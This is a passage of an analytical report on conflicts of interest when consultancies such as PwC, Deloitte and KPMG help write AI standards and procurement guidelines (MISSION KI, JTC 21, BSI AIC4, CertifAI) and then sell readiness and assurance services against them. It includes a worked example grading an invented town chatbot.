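In a secondment, a firm lends an employee to another organisation, often while still paying their salary. The employee can draft a document that carries only the host's name on the cover, then return to the firm knowing the text better than anyone else there. Shared branding makes the firm's involvement easier to see, because its name appears beside the public body's.

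Deloitte's *Guidelines for AI procurement in government* presents the World Economic Forum's guidelines on how governments should buy AI as the work of the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, in partnership with Deloitte, the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and other contributors. Deloitte does not mention lending staff, so this is shared branding rather than an established secondment. Nor does it say which partner wrote what, though it introduces the ten recommendations with "we recommend".

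Most of the recommendations are hard to object to. Governments should define the public benefit of using AI, follow relevant laws, check whether the necessary data exist and state their limits. They should also put together a team from several disciplines and create a level playing field among suppliers. Deloitte is a large supplier itself, so it gave up some advantage, at least on paper, by endorsing the last recommendation.

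Two other recommendations in the guidelines are good advice that can also benefit the adviser. One is to choose contracts that allow a system to develop in stages. This makes sense for AI, since a buyer rarely knows at the start what will work, but it also means the buyer settles more of the price later, when changing supplier is expensive. The other is to plan for support over the whole life of the tool, which is sensible but is also a service that consultancies sell. The guidelines are also meant to speed up the use of AI in government, an aim that a neutral author might have left out. They are less help to an official deciding whether to buy an AI system at all than to one who has already decided to buy.

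The recommendations are very loose as criteria. An assessor could not fail a ministry on "focus on algorithmic accountability and transparency" without first deciding what the ministry had to publish, and when. So the guidelines influence how officials think about purchases more than they determine the outcome of any particular one. Deloitte's influence through them is therefore real but very hard to measure.

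### The European standards committee

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations whose members are national bodies such as DIN in Germany. The national bodies nominate experts from manufacturers, consultancies, universities, public agencies and campaign groups to draft the standards, then vote on the result. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, and no agency buys the drafts from them.

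Standards committee work favours employers that can earn back its cost. Suppose a consultancy lets a senior employee spend one day a week on a committee for two years, or about 90 days, at €1,000 a day. The €90,000 is a reasonable investment for a firm that expects to advise companies on the finished standard. A charity that sends someone for the same 90 days has no later sales to cover the cost, and it may have nobody else who can do that person's regular work.

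Critics of such committees often count members by employer. A count shows who can afford to attend, but it can overstate or understate their influence. One expert who drafts a clause has more influence than ten who only vote on it. A count by employer also leaves out consultants' clients, so it could group an adviser to a large AI company with an adviser to hospitals. To judge influence, an outsider would need to know who proposed each passage and who was paying for that person's time.

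The committee's draft on quality management is EN 18286, published in German as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). It starts by setting out how a company identifies the legal requirements that apply to it and decides which of its activities the management system has to cover. An annex matches the clauses of the standard to the articles of the Act.

The annex matters because, under the AI Act, a company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal. A regulator can still challenge the company, but it has to start from that presumption. A company can legally ignore the standard, but it must then show that it complies some other way and pay lawyers and engineers to work out how, so most companies will probably follow the standard.

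A standards committee gives outsiders a better opportunity to object than the other routes do. DIN published the draft in November 2025 for comment before the final vote, and the Commission can decline to publish the reference. The MindForge companies wrote their toolkit among themselves, although MAS did consult the public on the guidelines the toolkit supports. But commenting usefully on a quality management standard takes expertise and several days of work, and the people who have both often sit on the committee.

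### How a voluntary text gains force

No law requires anyone to use the German standard for low-risk AI. VDE points out that the AI Act imposes only transparency duties on such systems. The standard will become hard to avoid only if other people start to ask for it.

Government endorsement helps a standard gain users even when nobody is required to follow it. A federal minister announced MISSION KI, and VDE tells potential clients that the ministry initiated the standard. Deloitte writes in its account of the procurement guidelines that discussions of AI standards in the market are often heavily influenced by "a government's moral authority and credibility" and by its purchasing power. A vendor choosing between two voluntary standards will tend to pick the one a ministry backs, because customers are more likely to recognise it.

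Public buyers exert their purchasing power through tenders. A city that wants a chatbot could require every bidder to submit a report under the German standard, or could award five points out of 100 for one. If a bidder with a report is three points behind a bidder without one on everything else, the five points win it the contract, and the loser has a reason to prepare a report for the next tender. EU procurement law reduces this pressure by requiring buyers who ask for a particular label to accept equivalent ones. But a small company may still find it cheaper to use the named standard than to prove that another is equivalent.

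Public buyers could add such a requirement to existing model contract clauses. The European Commission's *Mustervertragsklauseln für die Vergabe öffentlicher Aufträge für KI ohne hohes Risiko* (2025) provides clauses for public bodies that buy AI below the high-risk level, roughly the systems that the German standard covers. The Commission stresses that the clauses are a working document and do not state its official position. A town council with no specialist lawyer may copy them anyway. They would then bind the supplier under contract law, and the council could withhold payment or end the contract if the supplier broke them.

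Customers can have the same effect without a public tender. MAS expects financial institutions to manage the risks of AI they obtain from third parties. It may have no authority over a software company in another country, but a Singaporean bank can refuse to buy from that company until the company answers its questions. Banks that use the MindForge toolkit will probably take many of their questions from it. A vendor with several such customers would find it easier to prepare one set of answers than to argue with each bank. Even if the vendor had never heard of the consortium, the toolkit would become a condition of doing business with those banks.

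A reference in law is the strongest step, and JTC 21 writes with that step in mind, while the German consortium and the companies in Veritas wrote for voluntary use. A vague criterion is acceptable in voluntary guidance, but when a buyer later copies it into a contract, it leads to a dispute over whether the supplier has to pay a penalty. Procurement officers seldom have the time or knowledge to rewrite a technical text before they cite it, so the original wording is likely to stay unchanged at every step.

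The wording can also stay in use after the project that produced it ends. MISSION KI ended in December 2025. A city that cites the standard in a 2028 tender will hold bidders to criteria from 2025, unless someone has taken on and funded their revision.

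## How a co-written German standard turns values into a pass or fail

A company that applies MISSION KI's quality standard for low-risk AI gets a pass or a fail. It decides how much protection its system needs, grades what it has done to provide that protection, and compares the two. PwC Germany and four other organisations wrote the standard and designed these steps, and some of their choices can affect the result as much as the quality of the AI does.

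### From a value to a grade

The company first describes what the system is for, its main components and the setting in which people will use it. It then analyses its protection needs by working out what damage could follow if the system did not work as intended, and rates each need as high, moderate or low.

Next, the company assesses the system on six quality dimensions: reliability; AI-specific cybersecurity; data quality, protection and governance; non-discrimination; transparency; and human oversight and control. Nobody can grade "transparency" directly, so the drafters divided each dimension into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observables, which an assessor can check. For a chatbot, one transparency criterion might be communication with the public. An indicator could be whether users know they are dealing with a machine, and an observable could be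 whether the chat window displays a notice before the first answer.

The assessor grades every observable from A, the strongest fulfilment, to D, which means the system does not meet the requirement. According to the OECD entry on the standard, the grades correspond to concrete expectations about the analyses a company has carried out, the measures it has put in place and, where relevant, its explicit acceptance of the remaining risk. The observables' grades combine into a grade for the criterion, which must reach the minimum for its protection need. That minimum is an A when the need is high. The OECD entry does not give the minimum for a moderate or low need, or the rule for combining grades.

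The choice of dimensions already excludes some concerns. The drafters started from the 2019 ethics guidelines of a European Commission expert group, which list seven requirements. The German standard splits one of these, technical robustness and safety, into two dimensions, reliability and cybersecurity. It has no separate dimension for accountability or for societal and environmental well-being. A company's chatbot could therefore pass even if it used far more electricity than it needed.

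The drafters also decided that every company must examine reliability but can mark the other dimensions wholly or partly "not applicable" under set conditions. According to the OECD entry, for example, non-discrimination plays a minor role in an AI system that optimises power distribution, because the system decides on technical parameters, and transparency matters more. That is plausible for routine grid balancing, but such a system could also choose which district loses power first in a shortage. If it favoured districts with newer cables, and poorer districts had older ones, a technical parameter would produce an unequal result. A company that had marked non-discrimination as not applicable would not look for this.

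### A town's enquiry chatbot

Suppose a town runs a chatbot that answers questions about bin collections, parking permits and registering a new address. The town, its test results and the grades below are invented. The example also assumes two rules that do not come from the standard: a moderate need requires at least a B and a low need at least a C, and a criterion takes the lowest grade among its observables.

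| Criterion | Protection need | Observables and their grades | Criterion grade | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and robustness | Moderate | Right answers to 372 of 400 questions from the town's phone log: B. Right answers to 88 of 100 misspelled questions: B | B | B | Pass |
| Accessibility and universal design | High | Works with screen readers: A. Works without a mouse: A. Right answers to 81 of 100 questions in Turkish: B | B | A | Fail |
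| External communication | Moderate | Notice that the user is talking to an AI: A. Page listing what the chatbot cannot answer: B | B | B | Pass |
| Human supervision | Low | Staff read a sample of chats every month: B. An official can switch the chatbot off, but only in office hours: C | C | C | Pass |

The chatbot fails overall because it has to reach the minimum on every criterion. The town can improve the Turkish answers, which might take a supplier two months, or reconsider the protection need. A project manager might point out that residents can also phone the town hall, and that a wrong answer about bin day does them very little harm. If the town accepts this and lowers the need for accessibility from high to moderate, the minimum drops to B and the chatbot passes on the same evidence. Turkish speakers still get a wrong answer to 19 questions in 100, against 7 in 100 for the questions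 from the phone log.

The project manager may be right. The first rating could have been too cautious, and the protection-needs analysis is meant to spare companies from perfecting things that hardly matter. But the person who sets the rating usually wants the system to pass, and if the grades come first, that person can see which rating to change. A buyer reading such a report should look at the protection needs before the grades, and could also ask whether the company finalized its ratings before it saw any test results.

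The rule for combining grades can matter just as much. Suppose the town instead averaged the grades, counting A as 4, B as 3, C as 2 and D as 1, and rounded to the nearest grade. The accessibility grades of A, A and B would average 3.67, which rounds to an A, so the chatbot would pass even with a high protection need. Grades of A, A and D would average exactly 3, or a B, which would satisfy a moderate need even though the chatbot completely failed one requirement. Taking the lowest grade prevents this, but then a poor grade on one trivial observable can make a good system fail.

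Drafters also have to choose whether to compare grades with needs for each criterion or for each value as a whole. The OECD entry says the November 2025 standard compares them by criterion, but a passage further down, which seems to describe an earlier version, compares them for each of the six values. Accessibility is one of three topics under non-discrimination, along with the avoidance of unjustified bias and the participation of stakeholders. If the grades were averaged, As for the other two topics could hide the town's B for accessibility, and a reader of the final result would not learn that the chatbot was worse in Turkish.

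### What counts as evidence and what a pass means

The wording of an observable determines what kind of evidence an assessor needs. The drafters could have written the one about languages in two ways:

- The town has a procedure for testing the chatbot in the main languages its residents speak, and keeps the results.
- The chatbot answers at least 90% of test questions correctly in each of those languages.

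With the first wording, the town could earn an A by producing the procedure and a folder of results, even though the results included the 81%. An assessor could check this in an afternoon. With the second wording, the town would not earn an A, and the assessor would need test questions, a Turkish speaker and access to the chatbot.

The six dimensions suit different wordings. VDE's *AI and Quality* (2026) explains accuracy as whether outputs match a known right answer, and data governance as a framework of rules, processes, roles and policies. The German standard calls for both measuring outputs and reading documents, and its online portal gives companies access to testing tools. A company that wants a quick result still has a reason to rely on documents wherever the catalogue allows this.

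The standard makes outside validation optional, so the town's own staff can grade the chatbot. A public buyer who wants more than a supplier's own grades can ask for outside validation in the tender, which would presumably raise the price.

A pass also means only that the measures a company has documented appear appropriate to the needs it has identified. The OECD entry calls this a plausibility check. The standard does not quantify the risk that remains. If residents put 4,000 questions a month to the town's chatbot and 93% of the answers are right, about 280 are wrong. A report could include the 93% as evidence, but a councillor could not tell from a pass whether those 280 errors gave residents the wrong opening hours or caused them to miss deadlines for registering an address. Quantifying the harm would require data about what residents did with the wrong answers, which few towns collect.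 The drafters therefore had a fair reason to leave it out, but a councillor may still take a pass to mean that the remaining risk is small.

The result applies only to the version that the company assessed, and it lapses if the intended purpose changes, outside conditions shift materially, or someone significantly modifies the system. Many chatbots run on a language model that another company updates, sometimes without much notice. If the supplier replaced the model, the town would have to decide whether this was a significant modification and, if so, repeat at least part of the assessment. The rule protects buyers from outdated results, but it can also turn a single assessment into regular work for whoever the town pays to help.

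### AIC4, a catalogue that suits accountants

One of the German standard's sources, BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021), is much more closely suited to a single profession, auditing. It sets a baseline level of security that independent auditors can reliably assess. It covers security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. BSI wrote it as an extension of C5, its catalogue for ordinary cloud services, and AIC4 audits can follow the same approach as C5 audits.

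In the foreword to BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing* (C5, 2020), the agency's president explained that accountants, not BSI, carry out C5 audits, and that C5 adds cloud security to the audits they already offer. The profession also contributed to the text. BSI drew on criteria from the American Institute of CPAs and a statement by the German institute of auditors, alongside international security standards and a French government catalogue. Cloud providers, customers and competing audit firms took part in the workshops BSI held when it revised C5. The audit firms therefore had a say in criteria that clients would later pay them to check, although BSI was in charge and other groups could object.

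BSI made the C5 audit fairly demanding. It has to follow ISAE 3000 or an equivalent and give reasonable assurance. A type 1 audit report covers whether a provider has suitable controls in place on a particular date, and a type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period. BSI accepts a type 1 report only for a service's first audit.

Even a type 2 report may contain little about an AI system's behaviour. Suppose a provider requires staff to test every new version of a model before release, and it releases 12 versions in six months. The accountant might pick five and check that staff ran the tests, recorded the results and held back any version that scored below the provider's pass mark. If that mark was 80%, the accountant can confirm that staff applied it consistently, but this does not show that 80% was good enough for the customers.

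Some AIC4 criteria leave even more to the provider. The provider analyses how explainable its system needs to be, then takes the measures that analysis calls for. BSI concedes that providers' decisions significantly shape these criteria, so it requires the audit report to record the need, the measures and their limits. For robustness, providers must analyse what could go wrong and put safeguards in place. One criterion requires them to consider AI-specific attacks in their risk management. An accountant can check this by reading the risk register, but a specialist in attacking models would also want to try some of the attacks.

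AIC4 is also narrower than its list of areas suggests. BSI has no mandate on ethical questions, so it included bias only where it affects information security. The town's weak Turkish answers would probably fall outside its criteria. An AIC4 audit also doesn't establish whether the provider handles personal data lawfully.

BSI does not choose the accountants who carry out the audits, and it neither receives nor reviews their reports. According to BSI's C5 catalogue, the accountants work for the cloud provider, not for its customers. BSI advises AIC4 customers to request a report about once a year, study it closely and decide whether the service is secure enough for their purpose. If they misjudge this, they bear the remaining risk. A large bank can probably manage such a study, but a small town that buys a chatbot through a reseller may have no one able to do it.

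### The case for examining controls

BSI had practical reasons to write criteria about controls, since AI research at the time offered few reliable alternatives. In its guidance on AIC4, BSI says it is an open question how far anyone can audit robustness or explainability. If BSI had required a fixed score on a test that researchers did not trust, providers would have tuned their models to that test, and customers would have gained little.

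According to the foreword to C5, cloud services work in such different ways that specific measures are hard to standardise, but people can agree on security goals. BSI therefore set the goals and let providers choose how to meet them. The president added that a national agency could hardly do all the audits alone, since most cloud services operate worldwide, but that international audit firms could.

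Cost is another reason to use an audit. A provider with 500 customers could answer 500 questionnaires, but the answers would be hard to compare and not very binding. One accountant's report can serve all the customers. A provider that already has a SOC audit can schedule the C5 audit alongside it and use many of the same records for both.

The best argument for controls is that systems change. In the example of the provider with 12 releases, a laboratory that tested the model in January would have tested only one of the 12 versions. The accountant's report would at least show whether the provider tested the others. For a system that changes every two weeks, evidence that someone competent tests each version may be more useful than an excellent test of a version that no longer exists.

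This argument depends on the provider's tests being good, and an outsider can judge that only by repeating some of them. An assessor could check the controls for the whole period and rerun a few of the provider's tests on the current version. BSI has since moved in this direction with its finance catalogue, which, according to usd, links procedural questions with technical testing.

### How the wording creates demand

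If BSI had required cloud providers to withstand specified attacks at a specified rate, testing laboratories would have been the obvious assessors, and accountants would have had to hire or subcontract them. PwC's *Quo Vadis AI?*, a brochure from September 2021, treats AIC4 as a guide to processes and controls, and describes technical validation as an addition that "may be necessary". Technical validation here means running the model to check, for example, how it reacts to manipulated inputs or whether it treats male and female loan applicants differently. A client could therefore commission work on controls first, then either pay separately for tests of the model's behaviour or skip them.

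Building AIC4 on top of C5 adds to the demand, because BSI says a customer usually needs both reports to judge a service. KPMG tells providers they need a valid C5 attestation to have an AIC4 audit. BSI also treats C5 as a prerequisite, but adds that a provider could in principle combine AIC4 with a comparable catalogue for cloud services, an option KPMG's page does not mention.

Buyers' rules can then put pressure on cloud providers to obtain the reports. PwC's *The Digital Act permits the processing of health data in the cloud* warns that providers without a C5 report may be unable to take part in tenders run by healthcare organisations. New editions also create work. KPMG reports that BSI has replaced the 2020 edition with a much larger one, C5:2026, which becomes binding for audit periods from June 2027. KPMG strongly recommends that providers adopt it early. BSI has decided not to update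 AIC4 while international work on test criteria and methods continues.

Under the German quality standard, a company can grade itself, so it doesn't need to buy an audit. It is more likely to want advice on the decisions that determine the result. In the example of the town, two months of work on the Turkish answers might cost €20,000, while a morning workshop on protection needs might cost €1,500 and lead to the same pass. VDE already sells that kind of help. An honest adviser will sometimes tell a client that a protection need is higher than the client hoped, which gives the client less reason to recommend the adviser.

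Sellers may also describe a framework as more official than it is. KPMG offers cloud providers help in "preparing for or obtaining AIC4 certification" and warns that providers without C5 or AIC4 certification could lose tenders. According to BSI, there is no procedure for certifying that a provider meets the AIC4 criteria. KPMG may be using "certification" loosely to mean an accountant's attestation, but a procurement officer who copied the word into a tender would require a certificate that no bidder could obtain.

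## Conflicts when one firm writes the criteria, prepares the client and judges the result

The Big Four all sell both AI assessments and help in preparing for them. PwC also helped write Germany's standard for low-risk AI, and Deloitte put its name to international guidelines on how governments should buy AI. Accountants' rules often forbid selling both services to the same client, but a firm can sell them to different clients. The firms' websites still present preparation and assessment side by side, sometimes under a single name.

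### The services around a framework

PwC's *Assurance for AI* advertises a service that starts with an assessment of the client's readiness and ends with formal, independent assurance over how the client governs and operates its AI. The readiness assessment saves money, since a full examination of a company that has kept no records is a waste. But PwC may already have told the client that it is ready before the formal examination begins.

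PwC UK (2025) launched its version in July 2025, offering formal independent assurance over AI for the first time. The assurance covers a client's controls, while PwC UK lists tests of whether a system is accurate, fair and robust among the advisory services it had sold for years. A council might read that PwC had given assurance over a chatbot's controls and also tested the chatbot, and not realise that the tests were advice to the developer.

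KPMG launched a set of services called AI Trust in May 2025. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* reports that the firm added others that September, from risk assessments and hands-on testing to formal attestation. On KPMG's global website, *Building trust into AI and AI agents from day one* uses "AI assurance" to mean examining evidence and reporting on a client's controls. A brochure from the American firm uses the same term for a readiness service that helps clients make sure they have the controls they need. A procurement officer who asks a vendor for "KPMG AI assurance" could receive proof of either service.

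Deloitte expanded its American services in August 2026 and presented the combination of advice and assurance as an advantage (Deloitte, 2026). It offers to redesign a client's controls, validate its models and assess its readiness against standards. A week earlier, it had launched ControlCatalyst.AI, a suite of AI tools for internal audit, compliance and the controls behind financial reports (Deloitte, 2026). A company could have Deloitte redesign its controls, run them with Deloitte's software, and then ask Deloitte for an independent opinion on them. Professional rules would probably stop Deloitte from giving that opinion, but its announcement of the expanded services does not specify which combinations of work it would refuse. In the United States, EY lists AI audit readiness on the same page as attestation and ISO certification.

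Testing companies do this too. DEKRA, a German one, sells readiness and gap assessments for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, alongside accredited certification to it. A gap assessment is close to an early audit if the assessor only lists what is missing, but it becomes advice once the assessor explains how to fix it.

In Singapore, KPMG fills all three roles with Trusted AI Assurance, a framework it wrote and assesses companies against. According to *Trusted AI Assurance*, a page on the website of the government's Economic Development Board (EDB), every assessment comes with consultancy guidance from KPMG or its partners. TechNode Global reported that KPMG introduced the framework at an event where a minister of state and the head of the EDB launched a wider AI initiative. The EDB page describes the assessment as independent but also says that it is not a certification exercise.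 The arrangement is convenient and fairly harmless for a board that wants to know its own company's weaknesses. It is riskier for a customer who relies on the result, because KPMG earns more if the assessment finds problems that KPMG can fix, and later has to judge whether its own fixes worked.

### Alliances with AI vendors

According to Inside Public Accounting's *KPMG Launches AI Trust Services* (2025), KPMG built AI Trust with technology from ServiceNow, a software company it calls a longstanding global alliance partner. In a brochure, KPMG (2026) describes its alliances and start-ups as central to giving clients a competitive advantage. Deloitte works with technology providers and "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, to build controls into their AI products from the start.

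Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling system from a cloud company, and Deloitte helped design the system's controls. The hospital then hires Deloitte to give assurance over its use of AI. Deloitte has never advised the hospital, so a check of its past work for that client would find no conflict. Yet it would be examining controls it helped design, in a product sold by a company it wants to keep working with. Deloitte's knowledge of the product would help it find faults, but its alliance with the cloud company would discourage it from reporting them. The trade site Consultancy.uk raised this concern in *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025), pointing to the firms' many partnerships with the largest AI providers.

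An alliance can also begin when one firm certifies another's product. AIUC, the company behind a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, has certified one of KPMG's agents. KPMG is also joining a consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape such standards. AIUC's co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, said the deal could lead to "a broader assurance relationship". That could mean many things, but if KPMG later assessed other companies against AIUC-1, it would be judging them by a standard that its own agent had passed and that it was helping to revise.

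### CertifAI

DEKRA, PwC Germany and the City of Hamburg's innovation fund announced in July 2022 that they planned to launch a company to certify AI. Competition authorities had cleared the joint venture, CertifAI, by June 2023, according to *Way cleared for international certification provider for AI* (2023), a press release from CMS, the law firm that advised DEKRA. CertifAI was to accompany AI products from development to completion, and to test and certify them. If it did all of this for one product, it would be certifying a product it had helped develop.

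Petra Justenhoven, the spokesperson for PwC Germany's management, said that the shareholders DEKRA and PwC brought different things to the company: DEKRA its experience in testing, and PwC its view of AI's risks and opportunities. She said that PwC's contribution was also where "our role in shaping regulatory issues pays off" (DEKRA, *Joint Venture*, 2022). She may have meant only that people who follow regulation closely give better advice, but firms rarely say in public that taking part in rule-making has commercial value. Sixteen months later, PwC Germany and CertifAI both joined the consortium that wrote the German quality standard.

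The same three shareholders owned CertifAI in August 2023, according to DEKRA's *Jan Zawadzki to be appointed new CTO at CertifAI* (2023). There is little public evidence of who has owned it since. DEKRA's undated page *Cooperation Partners* and the profile of the PwC partner Hendrik Reese both describe a joint venture, but neither establishes who owns it in December 2026. Neither DEKRA's original announcement nor the law firm's press release gives the size of each stake. A public buyer wanting to know whether PwC would profit from a CertifAI certificate would have to check the company's current shareholder list.

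Hamburg's stake creates a conflict on the public side as well. If city departments began asking suppliers for AI certificates, some of the fees could go to a company the city's own fund had invested in. Justenhoven read the city's involvement as proof of the public interest in trustworthy AI, which is also reasonable.

CertifAI's chief executive at the time, Robert Kilian, advised the German parliament on how to apply the AI Act. His written statement, *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kilian, 2024), includes a section on testing AI systems and assessing their conformity, which was CertifAI's business. He asked for lean implementation without duplicate approval procedures, and recommended fitting checks on AI into the existing approval process for vehicles. Carmakers and small AI developers had good reasons to want this, but it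 would also suit a certifier that specialised in products and planned to help clients with automotive standards. The title page discloses both his job at CertifAI and his seat on the board of the German AI Association.

He has since moved from a certifier to a certified company. By June 2026 he was chief legal officer of Noxtua, a legal AI company that holds a C5 attestation and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That month the European Commission appointed him to the forum that advises it on the AI Act, including technical standards, where he represents the association's member companies (Noxtua's *Dr. Robert Kilian appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026)). Few people know how both kinds of company work, so his appointment is understandable. But a rule that assigns these roles to separate firms would not stop one person from holding several of them over the years.

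### The accountants' five threats

The accounting profession's international code of ethics lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's judgment. *AI assessments*, a policy paper by EY and the accountancy bodies ACCA and IFAC, recommends the code as one basis for holding AI assessors to account. The code's categories can describe the conflicts that arise when, for example, a consultancy that co-wrote a national AI framework assesses a vendor's chatbot against it.

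A *self-interest* threat exists when a financial or other interest could sway the assessor's judgment. The consultancy wants to keep the vendor as a client. It also wants other companies to adopt the framework it wrote, and they are less likely to if most early applicants fail. The consultancy therefore has a reason to be lenient in the first year, even with a vendor that buys nothing else from it.

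*Self-review* is most obvious when the consultancy has prepared the vendor for the assessment. It also arises, less obviously, when the consultancy wrote the criteria. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant must decide whether the criteria are suitable before using them, and EY's paper describes suitable criteria as relevant, objective, measurable and complete. A consultancy that found a serious gap in criteria it wrote would have to declare its own text unsuitable, an embarrassment an outsider would not face.

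An *advocacy* threat arises when an accountant promotes a client's position so far that it compromises the accountant's objectivity. For example, the consultancy might have argued on the drafting committee, on behalf of several vendors, that 85% accuracy was good enough for public chatbots. If it later assesses a chatbot that scores 86%, it can hardly call it unsafe without contradicting its earlier argument.

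*Familiarity* means that a long or close relationship makes an assessor too sympathetic. In financial audits, firms have to replace the lead partner after some years. Nobody rotates the members of a drafting group, who may know each other well from two years of meetings by the time the first assessment begins.

Finally, *intimidation* covers actual or perceived pressure on the consultancy. A vendor might threaten to use another assessor, and an allied cloud company might hint that it could find another partner. Pressure can also come from the public body that commissioned the framework, since a consultancy that fails that body's own chatbot may worry about losing the contract for the next edition.

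### Advance knowledge, demand and tools

The accountants' code addresses relationships that could distort an assessor's judgment of a client. But a firm that writes a framework could also profit unfairly by using what it learned during drafting to sell advice, even if it leaves all assessments to other firms. The code has a separate duty of confidentiality for such cases, and a large accounting firm has broken that duty.

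Peter Collins, a PwC partner and the firm's head of international tax in Australia, leaked the Australian Treasury's plans for laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies, although he had signed confidentiality agreements. His colleagues approached multinationals with ways to limit the effect of one of these laws, which came into force in January 2016. The Tax Practitioners Board, which registers tax agents, ended Collins's registration and barred him from applying again for two years. It also found that PwC had failed to manage its conflicts of interest, and ordered it to train its staff. These findings became public in January 2023. That June, a Senate committee concluded in *PwC: A Calculated Breach of Trust* that the firm had spent years deliberately covering up the breach. PwC Australia later sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

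The parallel with AI criteria is imperfect. A company that learns of a tax law early can rearrange its affairs before the law starts, whereas early knowledge of a voluntary AI catalogue might give an adviser only a few months' lead over competitors. Early knowledge of a binding test, such as one an insurance regulator plans to impose, would be more valuable. The case also shows a weakness in confidentiality agreements. Collins signed them as an individual, but his colleagues won the clients, and the Treasury could not see what they were selling.

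Authors can also write criteria that create demand for their services. Deloitte's announcement in August 2026 cites its own report, which found that only 21% of companies had a mature governance model for AI agents. Deloitte sells help with building such models. The figure may be accurate, but "mature" has no fixed meaning, and a stricter definition would count more companies as needing help. If a public framework adopted a consultancy's definition of maturity, companies that had been managing well enough would fall short of it. The code's five threats do not cover this well, because the author gains from demand across the whole market and needs no relationship with any particular company.

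EY's paper is open to the same suspicion, although its advice is mostly sensible. It suggests that policymakers define what an assessment is for, explain its limits, build the supply of assessors, choose standards that match those of other countries, and consider whether to make assessments mandatory. Following this advice would increase demand for services EY sells. The paper says assessors should be able to show that they have no conflicts of interest, but none of its suggestions to policymakers deals with firms that both advise and assess, or that assess against criteria they wrote.

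A firm may also write criteria that suit its own tools. In December 2023, a month after CertifAI joined the German consortium, LatticeFlow announced that CertifAI's certification platform would include its technology for checking data quality and the robustness of models. CertifAI then had a reason to prefer criteria that LatticeFlow's software could test. If the software measured how a model copes with blurred images but not with unusual camera angles, a robustness criterion that mentioned only blur would look reasonable to most readers and let CertifAI test products at once while competitors built something similar. There is no evidence that this happened in the German standard, and the consortium's decision to release its own assessment software as open source makes it less likely.

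### When leniency pays

Advisory work can give an assessor a financial reason to pass a system that should fail. Suppose a firm charges a vendor €50,000 to assess a chatbot, whether it passes or fails. The vendor also plans to buy €400,000 of advice from the firm, which would earn the firm €100,000 in profit, but will take that work elsewhere if the chatbot fails. If the firm wrongly passes the chatbot and is found out, it loses €2 million in fines, compensation and other clients. On average, the firm would therefore gain from a wrong pass if the chance of being found out were below 5%.

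The assessment fee makes no difference, since the firm earns it either way. A wrong pass gains the firm €100,000 and costs it, on average, €2 million multiplied by the chance of exposure. The two are equal when:

chance of exposure = €100,000 ÷ €2,000,000 = 5%

Leniency is profitable on average if the chance of a penalty is below 5%. At 2%, the expected penalty is €40,000, and the firm gains an average of €60,000. At 10%, the expected penalty is €200,000, and the firm loses an average of €100,000.

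Without the advisory contract, the vendor can still punish a fail by choosing another assessor next year, which might cost the firm €10,000 in profit. Leniency then becomes unprofitable once the chance of exposure exceeds 0.5%, a tenth of the threshold with the contract. The firm still has some incentive to please the client, because the client pays for the assessment.

The partner who signs the report may have different incentives from the firm. Suppose the partner receives a €15,000 bonus for keeping the advisory contract and expects to lose €100,000 in income if someone exposes a wrong pass. The partner gains on average from a wrong pass as long as the chance of exposure is below 15%. At 10%, the partner's average gain is €5,000, even though the firm loses heavily.

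By choosing how the criteria are worded, the firm also influences how likely an undeserved pass is to be exposed. If the framework sets a minimum score for each language, a journalist can cast doubt on a pass by testing the system with 200 questions and the help of a Turkish speaker, but hardly anyone can if it asks only for "appropriate measures". Software updates make exposure even less likely, because the version the assessor examined may be gone by the time somebody complains.

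Few assessors make this calculation and then pass a system they know to be bad. The pressure is more likely to matter in borderline decisions, such as whether a small sample is large enough or whether a protection need is high or only moderate. An assessor can give the client the benefit of the doubt each time and believe that every decision was fair.

### The case for the firms

The firms' most practical argument is that expertise is scarce. An assessor of AI needs to understand the technology, the rules and the methods of collecting evidence, and EY's paper names a lack of qualified professionals as one obstacle to good assessments. Banning everyone who had drafted criteria or advised a client could leave nobody competent to do the work. This is a good reason to let a consultancy help write a framework, but not to let it also prepare and assess the same vendor, since another firm could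 do one of those jobs.

Large clients do have less choice. Suppose Deloitte audits a bank's accounts, and the bank buys AI advice from KPMG and PwC. If the bank wants a Big Four firm with no such ties to assess its AI, only EY is left, and EY may already supply its fraud-detection system. Britain's specialised AI assurance companies could do some of this work, if the bank's board accepted a less familiar firm.

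The firms also point to their professional duties. EY's paper explains that anyone giving assurance under ISAE 3000 must follow ethical requirements, understand the subject, gather enough evidence and state a conclusion. An accountant who ignores these duties can lose the right to practise, a penalty that most other AI evaluators do not face. This is an advantage over a start-up that can issue any report it likes. But the duties apply in full only to work done as formal assurance, and independence rules are generally stricter for audits of a company's accounts than for other assurance. A readiness report from the same firm has the same logo and may look much the same to a customer, but the rules behind it are far weaker. A reader can tell the difference by checking whether the report names the professional standard and gives an opinion under it.

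A firm with thousands of clients has a strong reason to protect its reputation by avoiding scandal. KPMG invited outside scrutiny of its own AI by having Schellman, an accredited certifier, assess KPMG International against ISO/IEC 42001, according to KPMG (2026). In the same announcement, KPMG offered clients a "roadmap" and a patent-pending method for achieving similar success, so it also used the certificate to advertise its readiness services. In Australia, PwC's reputation suffered so badly that the firm lost an entire line of business. But that loss came about seven years after PwC staff had used the Treasury's plans, and such a delayed penalty may do little to restrain a partner who has to meet this year's sales target.

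Finally, the firms argue that they can keep the work separate internally. PwC UK says that its formal assurance is "distinct from" its advisory services. Separate teams can prevent much of the harm if they have separate managers, files and bonuses, and if the firm refuses to assess clients it has prepared. PwC UK's announcement mentions none of these arrangements, and says that teams combining technical and audit skills will deliver the whole suite, including both assurance and advice. PwC UK may well have strict barriers that it saw no need to describe in a press release. A public body relying on one of its reports could ask who on the assessment team had advised the vendor in the past two years, and whether anyone's pay depended on further sales to the vendor.

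## Whether public bodies can check or replace the consultants' work

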